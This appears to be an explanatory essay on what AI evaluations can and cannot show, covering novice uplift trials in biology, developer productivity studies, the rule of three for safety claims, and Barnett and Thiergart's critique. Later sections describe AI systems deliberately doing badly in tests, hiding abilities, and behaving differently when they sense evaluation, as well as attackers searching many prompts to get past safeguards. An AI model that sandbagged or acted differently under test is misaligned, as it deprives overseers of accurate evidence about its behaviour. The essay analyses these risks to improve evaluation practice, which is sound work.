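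*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) found a much larger effect on work done entirely at a computer, where novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. The models often did better alone than novices did with their help, so the novices' answers did not reflect all of the models' ability. On one virology test, novices with models scored 28%, while the latest models scored 55% to 61% alone, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*.

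Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may not recognise a wrong answer or know what to ask next, whereas experts write the benchmark questions in precise technical language. Some of the knowledge may also be easier to show than to describe, and participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a later analysis of the participants' conversations and notebooks, attributes more of the failures to the models. It examines a step in which participants chose materials and a method before starting the practical work. The original analysis counted 56 people in the model group as having requested the right materials, but many had also requested wrong ones. Only 29 used a workable combination in their last attempt, and 12 of those succeeded. The success rate for the practical work may therefore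 have been as high as 41%, not the 21% implied by the original count.

If this analysis is right, part of the gap between written scores and laboratory results came from the second link, not the third. Materials can be chosen on paper, so a written test that included this step could have revealed the models' errors before anyone entered a laboratory. Rodriguez and colleagues also found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes, and they expect that a new trial could find a larger effect.

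### Developers with AI tools

According to *Vibe Coding* (2026), METR's first trial had sixteen experienced software developers work on their own projects, and AI tools from early 2025 slowed them down. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) contrasts this ordinary project work with the synthetic tasks in many earlier studies, which had generally found that AI made developers faster. The slowdown was 19%, with a 95% interval from 2% to 39%.

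That result is now mainly of historical interest. In a follow-up that began in August 2025, METR estimated that AI cut working time by 18% for ten of the original developers and by 4% for 47 new ones. Both confidence intervals include zero, and METR considers the estimates very weak evidence, partly because 30% to 50% of the developers said they had withheld some tasks from the study.

A study can underestimate how much time AI saves if developers withhold tasks that AI speeds up. Suppose a developer has 100 equally long tasks, and AI halves the time for 50 of them and makes no difference to the rest. AI would save her 25% of her time across all 100 tasks. If she withholds 30 of the tasks that AI speeds up, only 20 of those tasks remain among the 70 in the study, and the measured saving falls to 14%.

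Faster coding may still not produce much more software. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, and compared those who had adopted AI tools with similar developers from a year earlier. The tools raised the number of commits (saved sets of changes) by up to 180%, but projects by 50% and releases by only 30%. In four app marketplaces, the number of new apps grew moderately, but total use of new apps in their first three months didn't rise.

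Eastwood notes in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* that the researchers didn't estimate the most autonomous agents' effect on releases, because those agents can't release software directly. The 180% figure for commits includes those agents, so the two figures don't cover exactly the same tools.

Demirer and colleagues explain the drop by bottlenecks, since people still have to review changes and prepare releases. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. In a simplified version of their model, where code C and human review H count equally, output is

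Y = (½C⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

If code (C) and review (H) both start at 1, output (Y) does too. Tripling the code while review stays the same raises output by only 24%, and even unlimited code would raise it by no more than 26%.

The study wasn't a randomised trial. It measures software quality only indirectly, through ratings and downloads, and leaves out most software that companies write for their own use. But it shows how a benchmark score can accurately measure a model's coding ability and still be a poor guide to results. One bottleneck is getting changes accepted. In METR's review, maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI changes that passed automatic tests.

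### Safety claims and the rule of three

A safety claim concerns what a system will do and, often, what it won't do. For example, a company might claim that its agent won't delete customers' files without permission. A single success can prove that a system is able to do something, but a system could still do harm after any number of harmless runs.

Harmless runs can put a limit on how often harm occurs, by the 3/n rule for random tests. Suppose an agent deletes no files in 300 independent runs. If its true failure rate were p, the chance of this result would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which is about 5% when p is 1%. A rate above 1% would probably have shown up, so 1% is the 95% upper bound. For n runs, the bound is the solution of

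(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

which is close to 3/n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

If customers use the agent a million times, a failure rate at the 1% upper bound would mean 10,000 failures. The real number could be far lower, or even zero, but the test can't show that. To lower the bound to ten failures per million uses, the company would need 300,000 runs without a failure. A single failure in the original 300 runs would raise the bound to about 1.6%.

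The calculation assumes that the runs are independent, which they often aren't. An evaluator may have written 30 situations and reworded each one ten times. If the model always reacts to all ten versions in the same way, there are really only 30 runs, and the bound is about 10%. When the reactions within each group of m runs have a correlation of r, the effective number of runs is roughly

n / (1 + (m − 1)r)

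With groups of ten and a correlation of 0.5, 300 runs count as about 55, and the bound is about 5%.

The calculation also assumes that the test runs resemble real use. Suppose 1% of real requests are unlike anything in the test, perhaps because they come from an industry the test's designers didn't consider. The test doesn't measure how the agent handles these requests, so the agent could fail on all of them. The bound then rises from 1% to about 2%, or 20,000 failures in a million uses. Even when the requests look the same, the agent may behave differently in tests than in real use because of evaluation awareness.

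Attackers deliberately look for prompts that get past a model's safeguards. If one prompt in 10,000 works, a test with 300 random prompts has a 97% chance of missing the weakness. An attacker who tries 30,000 different prompts has a 95% chance of finding at least one that works, and can then use it repeatedly or publish it.

### What evaluations can establish about catastrophic risk

Barnett and Thiergart (2024) raise similar concerns in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*. Both worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. They accept that a system's successes in a test show the minimum it can do, and say that safeguards must cover at least those capabilities.

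They also think evaluations could in principle assess whether people can misuse an existing model. The evaluators would have to be better than the attackers at getting dangerous help from it. That is plausible if the attackers are amateurs, especially if the evaluators can retrain the model or remove its safeguards. It is much less plausible if the attackers are a well-funded state or if anyone can download the model.

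In their view, evaluations can't set an upper limit on what a model can do. They cite a test in which GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of the examples of a common software vulnerability. With a new harness, the same model exploited 71% in one attempt and all of them when allowed several.

They also argue that evaluations cannot reliably predict the next model's capabilities. Developers' safety policies often rely on detecting a weaker ability as a warning before a dangerous one appears. The warning may come too late if the two appear closer together than expected, and they may appear at the same time if the same improvement produces both.

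Barnett and Thiergart are most pessimistic about evaluating systems that pursue harmful goals of their own. Such a system might deliberately do badly in a test, or use abilities that its evaluators never discovered. Evaluators can set up a situation in which the system appears to have a chance to misbehave unnoticed. Misbehaviour would be an important finding, but good behaviour is weak evidence that the system is safe, because it may have realised it was being tested.

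They probably go too far in denying that tests can set upper limits on ability, if they mean that failed attempts to find an ability tell evaluators almost nothing. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a model has a dangerous ability, and that evaluators would find it 80% of the time if it did. If they search and find nothing, the chance that the model has the ability falls to 17%. Evaluators could estimate the 80% detection rate by having one team train models to hide an ability and seeing how often another team finds it. But a model that hides an ability without being trained to might do so in a way that neither team expected.

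The laboratory trial's pooled analysis found it unlikely that models from mid-2025 made novices more than 2.6 times as likely to succeed at a typical task. Hong and colleagues warn against treating this figure as a worst case, because newer models, better tools or more skilled users could change it.

### Whether to require evaluations anyway

Barnett and Thiergart don't conclude that governments should stop asking for evaluations. A dangerous result can justify safeguards even if a harmless one can't justify going without them. According to the Hindustan Times article, written virology tests influenced AI companies' recent decisions to add safety measures. Evaluations also give governments and companies shared evidence to debate.

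In an earlier paper, *Declare and Justify* (2024), Barnett and Thiergart propose that regulators require developers to state and justify the assumptions behind their evaluations. A company that reported 300 runs without a failure would have to explain why it considered the runs independent and similar to real use. If it couldn't justify its assumptions, or if the tests revealed unacceptable dangers, it would have to stop development.

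Without mandatory tests, even common and obvious failures might go unnoticed until a system was in use. The tests can also give false reassurance, since a company that passes may present its system as safe. That is a good reason to limit what a pass allows a company to claim or do, but not to drop the tests.

Drug regulators work with similar limits. A trial with 3,000 patients has only about a 26% chance of including anyone with a side effect that occurs in one patient in 10,000. Regulators still require trials because trials reveal more common harms. After approving a drug, they continue to collect reports from doctors. An AI developer can also release a model to a small group first and watch for failures, provided that people could recover from the first serious one.
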